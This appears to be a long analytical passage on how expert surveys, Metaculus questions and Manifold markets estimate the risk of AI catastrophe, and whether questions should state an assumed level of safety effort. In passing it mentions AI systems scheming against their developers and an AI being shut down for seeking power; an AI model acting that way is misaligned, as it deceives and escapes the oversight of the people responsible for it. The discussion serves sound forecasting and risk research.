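The institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe on the same scale as the XPT's, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

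| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, but panellists had to work out how much safety effort would accompany it. Their written reasons suggest they connected capabilities with safety effort. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. So the fivefold difference by 2100 reflects both more powerful technology and a less prepared world, and the answers don't show how much comes from each.

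Rapid progress could also provoke a stronger response. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before any single event could kill a tenth of humanity. This is plausible given the panel's own forecasts, since the median expert thought an AI disaster causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was more likely than not by 2050. Two people who are both told to assume rapid progress can therefore imagine very different government responses.

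The two rows also don't give an unconditional estimate, which would require the probability of each scenario and the risk in any future that fits neither. The panel had been asked about the scenarios before, but in an unusual form. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI in 2030 most resembles the rapid scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute's report at first presented the figure as a plain probability, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

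In the 2026 wave, panellists also forecast safety effort itself by estimating when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because both models were already out and the criteria required a restriction on release. A panellist who had predicted the directive exactly would have received no credit for it on this question, although she would have been right to allow for it when estimating the risk of catastrophe.

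### The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

The best-known Metaculus questions on AI catastrophe belong to the Ragnarök series, which a user called Tamay began in 2018. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers a fall of that size from any cause within five years or less. The next asks whether such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to AI. Its criterion, quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, is that the catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The third asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

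The word "principally" settles some cases that involve safety effort. If a company neglects a safeguard and its system then kills a billion people, the deaths count as an AI catastrophe. If a country starts a nuclear war to destroy a rival's AI laboratory, the deaths probably don't count, because they result from an attempt to stop AI. The criterion therefore excludes some of the harm that restraint might do, but forecasters still have to judge for themselves how much restraint to expect.

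The word "if" limits forecasters to futures in which a tenth of humanity has died. Safety effort of some kind has probably failed or fallen short in many of them. A forecaster who expects governments to control AI well but neglect pandemics will give AI a smaller share of the total than one who expects the opposite.

The three answers can be multiplied to give the chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity by 2100:

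P(AI kills at least 95%) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI, given a catastrophe) × P(at least 95%, given an AI catastrophe)

The autumn 2024 figures come from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. *Human extinction by 2100* (2017), a question by the user jzima, listed the first answer alongside its own in October 2025. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* had the second answer, and Metaculus listed the third.

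| Question | Autumn 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years | 30% | 33% (October 2025) |
| If so, AI is the cause | 37% | 25% (June 2026) |
| If so, the fall is at least 95% | 68% | 30% (June 2026) |
| Product | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The product fell by two-thirds, mostly because of the third question. Forecasters may have come to think that AI is less deadly, or that people would stop a catastrophe before it killed nearly everyone. The figure may also have changed because different people were answering. The number of forecasters on the third question rose from 226 to 329, and the community forecast dipped to 22% in August 2025 before recovering to 30%. The question doesn't separate the danger from the response, so we can't tell from its history which one people changed their minds about.

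Forecasts also vary widely. When 384 people had answered the second question, Metaculus showed a community forecast of 30% and a range of 10% to 66.6%. On the third, with 241 forecasters, it showed 45% and a range of 13% to 86%. Some of that spread may reflect different assumptions about safety effort, but people who agreed about safety effort could still disagree about the technology.

### Other extinction questions on Metaculus

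lbiii's question asks directly whether AI will cut the population below 5,000 before 2100, the same threshold as in the XPT. The community forecast was 2% in October 2025, from 76 people. In January 2025, with 44 forecasters, Metaculus had shown a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. For the mean to be so far above the median, the more worried half must have averaged something like 37%. The headline figure of 1% gave no hint of this.

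The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. In October 2025 the forecast for jzima's question, on human extinction from any cause by 2100, was 1%. Taken literally, the forecasts made AI alone more likely to bring humanity close to extinction than all causes together were to make it extinct. The thresholds may differ and the site rounds to whole percentages, so this needn't be a strict contradiction. But another Metaculus question gives a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million, about 5% of the present population. Applied to the 2.5% from the Ragnarök series, that implies an extinction risk of roughly half a percent, a quarter of the 2% on lbiii's question. An AI that had killed 95% of people might be more likely than a pandemic to kill the rest, which could explain some of the difference. More probably, different people answered each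 question and nobody had a reason to make the answers agree.

*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), a question by the user will_aldred, had a community forecast of 2% from 142 people in October 2025. The wording limits the time available for a response after AGI arrives but doesn't specify how much safety work people will have done before then.

### Conditional pairs

Metaculus also has a format, the conditional pair, that could be used to state a baseline. Forecasters give two probabilities for an outcome, one if a condition comes true and one if it doesn't. When the condition resolves, Metaculus annuls the half whose assumption was false, and nobody is scored on it. The other half stays open until the outcome is known.

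Suppose the condition is that governments ban the training of more powerful AI systems before 2030, and the outcome is an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2050. Write c for the ban. On the half that supposes a ban, a forecaster expects a penalty of

P(c) × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

where p is now the probability of the disaster given a ban. Multiplying by P(c) changes the size of the penalty but not the answer that makes it smallest, which is still q = p. She should therefore report her conditional estimate even if she thinks a ban very unlikely. With an extinction question the old problem returns, because nobody will be there to score either half.

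By the law of total probability, the unconditional estimate must also lie between the two conditional ones. A user commenting on Manifold's question about extinction before 2030 complained that Metaculus' extinction forecasts were "incompatible", and gave the example of a conditional question with the same criteria but a higher forecast. A higher forecast can be consistent, since the condition may describe a more dangerous world. The forecasts contradict each other if the condition's probability multiplied by the conditional estimate exceeds the unconditional estimate. For example, if extinction has a 1% chance overall and the condition has a 50% chance, the conditional estimate can't be above 2%.

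The Manifold market *Conditional on the following events* applies the idea to AI extinction, with the same threshold of 5,000 people. It puts the risk at 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030, and at 5% if it doesn't. It puts the risk at 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power, and at 13% if nobody does. The unconditional estimate has to be between 5% and 13% on the first pair and between 13% and 45% on the second. Both pairs can be right only if the estimate is exactly 13%, which requires that the revenue is certain to double on that schedule and the shutdown is certain not to happen. Very few people have traded in this market, so nobody has corrected the prices.

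The shutdown prices also show that a forecast conditional on safety effort need not measure the effect of that effort. Switching off a dangerous system is a safety measure, yet traders put the risk higher if a shutdown happens, presumably because they take it as a sign that dangerous systems exist.

Another condition in the same market comes much closer to a baseline. If an AI catastrophe occurs before 2050 and the response is insufficient, the market probability that AI reduces humanity below 5,000 before 2100 is 66%. If the response is not insufficient, the probability is 4%. There has been so little trading that these prices are barely evidence of what anyone believes, but the wording separates the danger from the response, which the main extinction questions don't do.

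This way of building questions draws partly on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested a method it calls conditional trees from May 2022 to October 2023. Its researchers interviewed 24 people to find earlier events that would shift their forecasts of AI extinction. Metaculus has a group of questions under the same name, including one on whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. In October 2025, the community forecast was 80%, from 34 people. The definition of "insufficient" matters because, if a judge could decide with hindsight, a later extinction would prove that the response had been insufficient, and a high risk after an insufficient response would be true almost by definition. A condition that somebody can check before the outcome, such as whether governments have passed a particular law by a given date, avoids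 this problem.

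## The case for leaving the baseline unstated

A question about whether something will happen doesn't have to specify what people will do about it. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down without stipulating how fast the fire brigade arrives, because the estimate already accounts for how likely quick and slow responses are. A respondent can likewise answer the ESPAI extinction question by estimating the probability of extinction at each level of safety effort and weighting it by how likely that level is. By the law of total probability, this gives a single well-defined number. AI Impacts' researchers seem to have wanted that number, since Grace and colleagues explain that they varied the wording of the extinction questions partly to learn "what respondents expect to happen".

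A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought that some forecasters do answer this way, and argued that part of their optimism must come from the possibility that governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. If so, forecasters' lack of great worry doesn't show that AI needs no regulation, since they may be predicting that regulation will prevent the disaster. On this view the plain question is fine, and the mistake is to treat the answer as a measure of how dangerous AI would be if nobody did anything.

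Specifying a level of effort can also create new ambiguities. Bensinger described his comparison world in some detail, but his respondents still interpreted it in several ways.

But the reader could say only that an "indeterminate share" of the forecasts allow for regulation. Whoever wrote the plain question had a definite meaning in mind, but respondents may answer a different question. At least one researcher has volunteered a conditional estimate. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he had entered only "70%" in a survey, nobody could have known that the estimate was conditional.

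The unconditional estimate also takes work, and ESPAI respondents have little time for it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that it takes about a quarter of an hour, and respondents also have to use that time to estimate when several technologies will arrive. Only about a tenth of those who took part in 2023 had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most of the others probably didn't work through the possible government responses and weight each one. They may have given a rough overall impression, which could be close to the unconditional estimate or could leave out government responses altogether.

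Grace combines differently worded extinction questions into one cautious claim, that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. This works for questions with different time frames, because a chance of at least 5% within 100 years means a chance of at least 5% over all time. It doesn't work for questions with different baselines, because the risk if all safety work stops can easily be higher than the overall risk. If many respondents assumed no further effort, a median of 5% would be compatible with an unconditional estimate well below 5%. It would still show that researchers take the danger seriously, and Grace says one reason for asking them is to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

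### Scoring, and forecasts that change what happens

Forecasting organisations also have reason to leave the baseline unstated because events will eventually settle the question for everyone who answered it. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute can score its panel's forecasts of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 whatever governments do in the meantime. In an article that Insider.gr published in Greek as *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg's journalists called the institute's surveys the best attempt they knew of to forecast AI, and described how it collects specific numerical predictions and then measures their accuracy.

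Williams's 70% is much harder to check. If governments regulate AI or the companies agree to slow down, and humanity is still here in three years, his estimate will be neither right nor wrong. The less likely a stated baseline is to come true, the more often this will happen. We will almost certainly never be able to test an estimate that assumes all safety work stops today.

Questions that leave the baseline unstated have the advantage that their forecasts can be scored against what happens. This is a good argument for using them to ask about disasters that people would survive, but not about extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Some conditional estimates can also be tested, because Metaculus scores them when the condition comes true.

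Another weakness of unconditional estimates is that publishing one may change the outcome and make the estimate wrong. Suppose a well-known forecaster believes the risk is 9% if she says nothing, and that each percentage point in the figure she publishes prompts enough safety work to cut the risk by half a point. If she publishes 9%, the risk falls to 4.5%. If she publishes 4.5%, the risk falls only to 6.75%. The only figure that would still be correct after she published it is 6%, which would cut the risk by 3 points, and to find it she has to predict her own influence. She could avoid this problem with a conditional estimate, that the risk is 9% if nobody acts on her forecast, because publishing it would not make it less accurate.

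A published risk estimate may have contributed to calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Around the time Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10%, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told his staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Insider.gr reports these events without claiming that the estimate caused the other two, and the July attack on Hugging Face may also have influenced both men. If the estimate did contribute, and the slowdown reduces the risk, an unconditional estimate should have accounted for that effect.

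A survey can have the same effect as a single expert. Grace says the paper on the first ESPAI round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. To be exactly right, a respondent would have to consider what the published median might lead governments to do. That correction is surely too small to bother with for one anonymous researcher among thousands, though it may not be for someone in Hubinger's position.

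### Whether a stated baseline leads the respondent

A questioner who states a baseline has to choose one, and can choose it to push answers in the direction they prefer. In the invented example with three levels of effort, a questioner could get either 30% or 3% from the same person by telling her which level to assume.

The Harvard audience poll by Kestin and Soares, which told people to assume "largely unimpeded" development, shows how stating a baseline might look to a sceptic. Soares co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A sceptic could fairly complain that someone who had already argued for that conclusion told people to assume that hardly anyone outside the companies would get in the way.

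A milder condition could have a similar effect. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm (more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) within five years at 10% "if more AI safeguards are not introduced". If the experts saw similar wording, it may have suggested to them that present safeguards are inadequate, which is part of what they were supposed to judge.

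AI Impacts has particular reason to be careful, because a Scientific American article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* has already criticized its survey. Its invitations don't mention risk, so that people who worry about AI aren't especially likely to take part. If it added a condition to its questions that raised the risk estimates, critics could easily attack the survey for it.

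But when a question doesn't state a baseline, other parts of the questionnaire can still influence the one respondents assume. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents answered questions about nearer risks, such as misinformation and authoritarian rulers using AI, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Someone who has just been thinking about authoritarian rulers may expect less help from governments when estimating the risk of extinction. It is unknown whether this affected the answers.

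A questioner can also state a baseline without choosing a level of safety effort, by asking for the probability of disaster in the actual future, including whatever people do to prevent it. AI Impacts seems to have meant its plain question this way, so the added wording adds no assumption. Mentioning prevention could lower some answers, but if those respondents had forgotten about it, their lower answers would be closer to what the question was meant to measure.

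### Keeping the same words from year to year

AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every round so it can report how opinion changes. The question about the long-run effects of HLMI goes back to 2016, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had added a condition to the newer, general extinction question in 2024, nobody could say how much of the rise in its median from 5% to 10% came from the new wording.

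Fixed wording also lets other researchers make comparisons. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general question word for word and compared their answers with those of the 2023 respondents, nine-tenths of whom had answered between 0% and 70%.

However, the baseline can change even when the wording stays the same, because safety effort and people's expectations of it change between rounds. Suppose a respondent considers only two possibilities, a strong response to AI risk and a weak one. The table shows two ways her answer could rise from 5% to 10%.

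| | Chance of a strong response | Risk if strong | Risk if weak | Unconditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 70% | 2% | 12% | 5% |
| Later survey, AI seems more dangerous | 70% | 4% | 24% | 10% |
| Later survey, strong response seems less likely | 20% | 2% | 12% | 10% |

The survey would record the same rise whether she had changed her mind about the technology, as in the second row, or only about politics, as in the third. A respondent who assumes that effort stays at its present level doesn't have a fixed baseline either, because that level changed between October 2023 and December 2024.

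The rise could also come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts approached researchers from the same six publication venues in both years, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The survey had changed more in 2023, when it expanded from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues could check the effect by looking separately at people from the original two, whose opinions were very similar to everyone else's. The effect of losing people who stopped replying is harder to check.

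Two other answers from 2024 are consistent with greater worry about the technology. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date by which researchers saw an even chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042, which leaves less time to prepare. The share who would be most optimistic with "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, although the total who preferred slower progress hardly changed. Neither result shows how much safety effort respondents expected, so they can't rule out the third row of the table.

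The ESPAI item on safety research asks about its priority relative to the present level, so the baseline moves as that level changes. The share of respondents who wanted more priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. If society gave safety research a higher priority over those years, respondents in 2024 wanted an increase from a higher level, and the percentages understate how far opinion has moved. The extinction question may also have a moving baseline, but readers can't tell from its wording.

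Comparability is a reason to keep a question's wording stable, whether or not the wording includes a baseline. The HLMI question includes an explicit assumption about science, and AI Impacts tracks the answers from round to round without difficulty. A survey can also add a new wording while keeping the old one. When AI Impacts introduced the deadline question in 2023, it kept the two older extinction questions.

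### What the think-aloud tests covered

Before running its survey, AI Impacts had test respondents take it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were reaching their answers. Its researchers then revised the questions. This is a serious method, and many polls do nothing like it. If test respondents had been badly confused about what to assume, some would probably have said so.

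Neither the AI Impacts account of these tests nor the main text of the 2023 survey paper records whether anyone discussed safety effort. The account also leaves out how many people took part and what they said about the extinction questions. So the tests are some evidence that people found the questions understandable, but they don't show that people assumed the same baseline.

A think-aloud test could easily miss the problem, because people who take it for granted that regulation will continue as it is don't notice that they have assumed anything. One such person might say that alignment looks hard but researchers have time, and settle on 5%. Another person might say much the same while expecting a treaty. Neither would sound confused, and the interviewer would discover the difference only by asking what each had assumed about governments.

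At least one other ambiguity remained after the testing. Grace acknowledges that it isn't entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind, because some of their written comments in the survey mention risks other than extinction. A follow-up question about what respondents assumed people would do to reduce the risk could provide similar evidence about the baseline.

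## The case for stating the baseline

A government deciding whether to pause the training of more powerful AI systems needs to know how much a pause would change the risk. Write R₀ for the risk without a pause, R₁ for the risk with one, and a for the probability that a pause happens. The unconditional estimate P is then

P = a × R₁ + (1 − a) × R₀

The government wants R₀ − R₁, but a survey that collects only P leaves R₀, R₁ and a unknown.

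Suppose two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, both answer 10%.

| | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Unconditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Ben | 50% | 8% | 12% | 10% |

Anna thinks a pause would give safety researchers the time they need. Ben thinks only the careful companies would obey it, letting a careless one take the lead. Anna should therefore want the government to impose a pause, and Ben should want it to do nothing, but a minister who saw only their survey answers would think they agreed.

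An unconditional estimate sets some limit on how much an action could help, because R₀ can't be more than P / (1 − a), the same limit that applies to Metaculus' conditional forecasts. If a respondent puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of a pause at 10%, she must think the risk without a pause is at most about 1.1%, so a pause could remove only about one percentage point. But if she is 99% sure governments will pause, she can answer 1% while believing that extinction is certain if they don't. A low estimate is therefore a reason to worry less only if the respondent wasn't counting on the action the government is considering.

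A charity choosing between grants has a harder version of this problem, because a single grant changes safety effort only slightly. It has to compare the risk with and without its grant, given everything other people will do anyway. The way XPT participants divided an extra $10,000 suggests where the money would do the most good, but not how much it would reduce the risk. The charity also needs to know the size of that reduction to compare a safety grant with one for malaria nets.

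Like the Manifold prices on shutting down an AI system, R₀ − R₁ can also reflect the circumstances that make a pause likely. The government needs each respondent's estimate for a pause that it imposes itself, with everything else unchanged.

### Fatalism and the dispute over P(doom)

A risk figure with no stated conditions can make the risk seem beyond our control. One critic of the term P(doom) complained that it "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk". The critic argued that people may then treat the number as though it were a constant of physics, when human behaviour could raise or lower it a lot.

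An unconditional estimate already accounts for what people will do, but the critic's complaint is that readers take the number fatalistically. The critic offered no evidence that they do. Some readers may instead become complacent if they hear a low figure and don't realise that the forecaster expected strict regulation. Both mistakes would be less likely if the forecaster gave two figures, such as 12% if companies carry on as they are and 4% if governments make them meet safety standards.

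Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and Soares's co-author, also dislikes P(doom). When people want to compare their views of how things work, he would rather they name the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Someone who answers "a worldwide ban on training larger models" and someone who answers "nothing beyond what companies already do" disagree about something a government can act on.

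Yudkowsky's question also doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, which could be the United Nations, American regulators or the companies themselves. Several measures might also be sufficient together even if none would be alone. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted one that leaves 50%, 10%, 1% or none. A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, where "replace the hinge" is a good answer without a probability, but the effects of a treaty are much harder to predict than those of a new hinge.

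Shlegeris keeps the probabilities and attaches conditions to them. He said he constantly thinks about the risk if AI systems scheme (secretly work against their developers) and the risk if they don't. He also considers the risk if the leading company is responsible and has a three-year lead. Whether systems scheme is mostly a fact about the technology, but a responsible company with a long lead is closer to a baseline, because the lead gives it time to spend on safety. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagree about the value of probabilities, but both want people to be explicit about the human response.

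### Ord's one in six and Shah's 90%

Some people who publish estimates already state their assumptions. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential this century, from any cause, at one in six. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview about his book *The Precipice*, he warns that this is "not a business as usual estimate". If people keep mostly ignoring the risks, his figure is about one in three. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks people will probably remove one, and could basically remove both with a serious effort.

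Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that perhaps the headline figure should be one in three, the difference between the risk under business as usual (R₀) and the risk that would remain after a determined effort (R₁). A government needs this number. In his book, however, Ord leads with one in six, and explains that a business-as-usual figure would overstate the chance that a catastrophe happens.

Even with both figures, readers can't tell how certain Ord is about how people will respond to the risk. The risk falls from one in three to one in six if people are certain to halve it, but also if there is an even chance that they remove all of it or do nothing. In the first case, a campaign to halve the risk achieves nothing, because that would happen anyway. In the second, a campaign that raises the chance of full success from 50% to 60% cuts the overall risk by more than three percentage points.

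Ord's estimate for AI alone is one in ten. He multiplies a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He supports the 20% by noting that alignment researchers find the work extremely difficult. The calculation doesn't show how strong a response to the risk he assumed, although he says near misses with AI or engineered pandemics would probably make people act. His two-to-one ratio is for all risks combined, so readers can't double the 10% to get his figure for AI under business as usual.

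Rohin Shah's estimate had a narrower baseline, which other people then reworded. AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. According to the transcript in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, interviewer Asya Bergal asked how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80% to 90%, then that it felt more like 90%. The summary above the transcript gives a 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause extinction by working against humans, even if current longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-term future) make no additional intervention. Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019) shortened this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention".

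These are different baselines. In the interview summary, only longtermists do nothing more, while companies, governments and other researchers continue as they would have done. In Bergal's short version, read literally, nobody does anything more. Shah can't have meant that. He was optimistic largely because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to properly correct safety problems as they appear, and those corrections are safety effort.

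In the online discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a commenter who had been collecting published estimates of AI risk listed the three wordings together. The commenter found the estimates hard to compare because everyone seemed to include different things in the risk. Shah replied that the longtermist version was the best of the three. He also pointed to a note in the transcript that he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own, so his figure excludes, for example, harm from people who deliberately misuse AI.

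Ord's and Shah's 10% estimates rest on different assumptions about safety effort, though a table of expert opinion would probably list them together. Ord's estimate includes all the safety effort he expects from anyone, while Shah's assumes no further work by one group. If Shah thought that work would reduce the risk at all, his unconditional estimate was below 10%. Ord also counts any permanent loss of control over the future, whereas the summary of Shah's view covers only extinction.

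Ord and Shah could both explain themselves to an interviewer, and even then Bergal left out part of Shah's baseline when she condensed it. A survey respondent who types a number into a box can't explain it, so the question has to include the baseline.

### What economists know about incomplete scenarios

Economists have encountered a version of this problem in surveys about choices. Manski (1999), in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios*, considered questions that give respondents only part of the information they would have when actually choosing. He concluded that the answers mix respondents' preferences with their expectations of future events that may affect the choice.

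The answer to the ESPAI extinction question depends on how much safety effort is made, which each respondent has to guess. Similarly, a researcher might ask someone whether she would take a better-paid job in another city, without mentioning the rents there. Suppose she would accept if rents are low and refuse if they are high, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they are low. If she has to choose between yes and no, she will probably say yes. The researcher can't tell whether she would take the job regardless of rent or just expects rents to be low.

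*Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities* (2011) describes Manski's remedy of asking respondents for the probability that they would make each choice. The woman in the example can then answer 70%, which reflects her uncertainty about rents. This gives some support for asking the plain extinction question, because ESPAI already collects probabilities.

But a probability doesn't separate her feelings about the job from her guess about rents. Someone who is 70% likely to accept the job whatever the rent is would give the same answer. The researcher could tell the two apart by asking again, specifying first a low rent and then a high one, just as a survey could specify two levels of safety effort. Manski's analysis also assumes that respondents recognise that their behaviour may depend on information they don't yet have. An AI researcher who estimates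 the risk of extinction without thinking about governments doesn't meet the equivalent condition.

Some evidence from ordinary life suggests that people fill such gaps differently. *Is the distribution of resolvable uncertainty Type I extreme value?* (2025) analyses four surveys in which people gave the probability that they would make various hypothetical choices. Respondents differed in their beliefs about resolvable uncertainty, which is what they didn't know when they answered but would know by the time they had to choose. In one survey, run by the New York Fed, 1,861 people each considered about 15 scenarios involving a possible move to another home. Close to three-quarters of them had no uncertainty about whether they would move in the next two years.

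Many of those people may have known that they weren't going to move. Nobody can be that sure about AI policy over the next century, so we can't apply the three-quarters figure to ESPAI. The variation is more relevant, because if people differ in how much they expect to learn before moving house, a subject they know well, they very probably also differ in what they expect governments and companies to do about AI.

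No wording will remove all of this variation. Weber (1999), in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, notes that any choice scenario a researcher describes is bound to be incomplete because real decisions have so much context. A survey that told respondents to assume an international treaty would still leave them to guess who had signed it and whether anyone was cheating, but it would at least prevent some from assuming a treaty while others assumed none.

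### Which baseline to state

When Koehler asked Ord what he meant by business as usual, Ord agreed that it was roughly what people are doing now, extrapolated into the future, but said it was quite hard to define. It could mean that trends stay at their present level or that they continue on their present course, and he thought an estimate that depends on either is much less clear than a plain best guess that something will happen. The phrase "business as usual" is indeed too vague to put in a survey without explanation. Vagueness is less of a problem for narrower conditions, such as whether a particular bill passes.

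A baseline of present conditions also becomes unrealistic quickly. In the dispute over P(doom), one suggestion was to separate the overall risk from the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions. This would distinguish how hard the problem is from how competently people will deal with it. Somebody objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the conditional number might drastically overestimate the danger, and expected people to quote it as a forecast of what will happen on the current path. Press coverage of Hubinger's estimate suggests that the concern about misquotation is justified, although journalists added a condition to his estimate instead of dropping one.

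Climate scientists have long stated their baselines. They estimate warming for several emissions pathways, each of which assumes a different amount of greenhouse gas emissions this century. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord calls the original four pathways "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". Many of the direst predictions assume the worst of them, RCP 8.5, but he considers it clear that the world is heading somewhere between the lower two. A sceptic could fairly conclude that people can keep basing alarming predictions on a stated baseline after it has stopped being realistic.

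But Ord could discount those predictions only because the scientists had specified the emissions pathway. Separating emissions from the climate's response to them also let him give two reasons why the existential risk from climate change has fallen. People lowered the risk by reducing emissions below business as usual. Scientists also found that the climate is unlikely to be as sensitive to carbon dioxide as they had feared. They now put the likely warming from a doubling of its concentration at 2.5°C to 4°C, rather than 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Nobody's actions changed the climate's sensitivity, so this second finding means the risk had been lower all along. When the median ESPAI estimate rises or falls, nobody can tell whether people changed the risk or learned that it had been different all along.

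No baseline is neutral, but stating two baselines gives a questioner less power to steer the answers. Anna and Ben would reveal their disagreement about a pause if a survey asked each of them for the risk with a pause and without one. The survey would have to keep its background assumptions the same in both questions, and the choice of those assumptions would still matter, because a pause presumably achieves more if companies are neglecting safety than if they are already careful.

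Respondents may also be bad at estimating risks in worlds they find hard to imagine. Shah told AI Impacts that he would put the chance of doom at around 70%, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He trusted this figure even less than most of his others, because "I feel like I don't know what that world looks like". He considered such a jump unlikely, and thought the world would be strange in many other ways if it happened.

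An instruction to assume that all safety work stops tomorrow would cause similar trouble. Respondents would have to imagine why it stopped, and a world war that closed the laboratories would change the risk very differently from a political backlash against safety research. They could much more easily imagine that one group of funders makes no more grants, or that a bill already before a legislature fails. These modest conditions are also more useful to a government or charity that has to decide on the bill or the grant. A pause is an intermediate case. Respondents who think one could well happen have probably considered what it would involve, but those who think it politically impossible would be guessing about a world they have had little reason to think about.

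## Framing effects and the view that the numbers are too unstable to use

The arguments for and against stating a baseline both assume that respondents have a fairly definite view of the risk, or would if they knew what to assume. A third position rejects this assumption and holds that answers about AI catastrophe change so much with trivial changes of wording that the numbers mean very little. On this view, clarifying the baseline would make the question more precise but the answers no more informative.

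The evidence for this view comes from framing effects, in which respondents answer differently because of a change in wording or format that should not alter the question's meaning.

### Lightning and "1 in X"

The most extreme framing effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The respondents were college graduates who, according to an account that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, came largely from the UK and the US. When the question asked for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. Another version first gave respondents the probabilities of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median for that version was 1 in 15 million.

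An estimate of 1 in 15 million is 750,000 times smaller than one of 5%. At 5%, extinction is 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning, and at 1 in 15 million it is 50 times less likely. A government would act very differently on the two estimates. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a policy that halved the risk would save an average of 200 million lives if the risk is 5%, but about 270 if it is 1 in 15 million. In the second case, a road-safety programme might well save more lives for the same money.

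The new version changed both the examples and the answer format, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe. The lightning example may have pulled estimates down towards the odds of freak accidents. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results pointed out that percentages can distort answers too, because they make people think of numbers from 1 to 99. This is known as anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust too little.

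The same reader wondered whether experts and superforecasters would show the effect. Another participant in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's results expected it to be weaker among experts and weaker still among superforecasters, but added that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be large. This participant guessed that the new format might cut experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude and superforecasters' by three. If we apply those guesses to the XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100, the experts' 3% becomes 3 in a million and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 4 in a million. Almost all of the estimated risk would disappear, and so would most of the gap between the two groups, which four months of debate failed to close.

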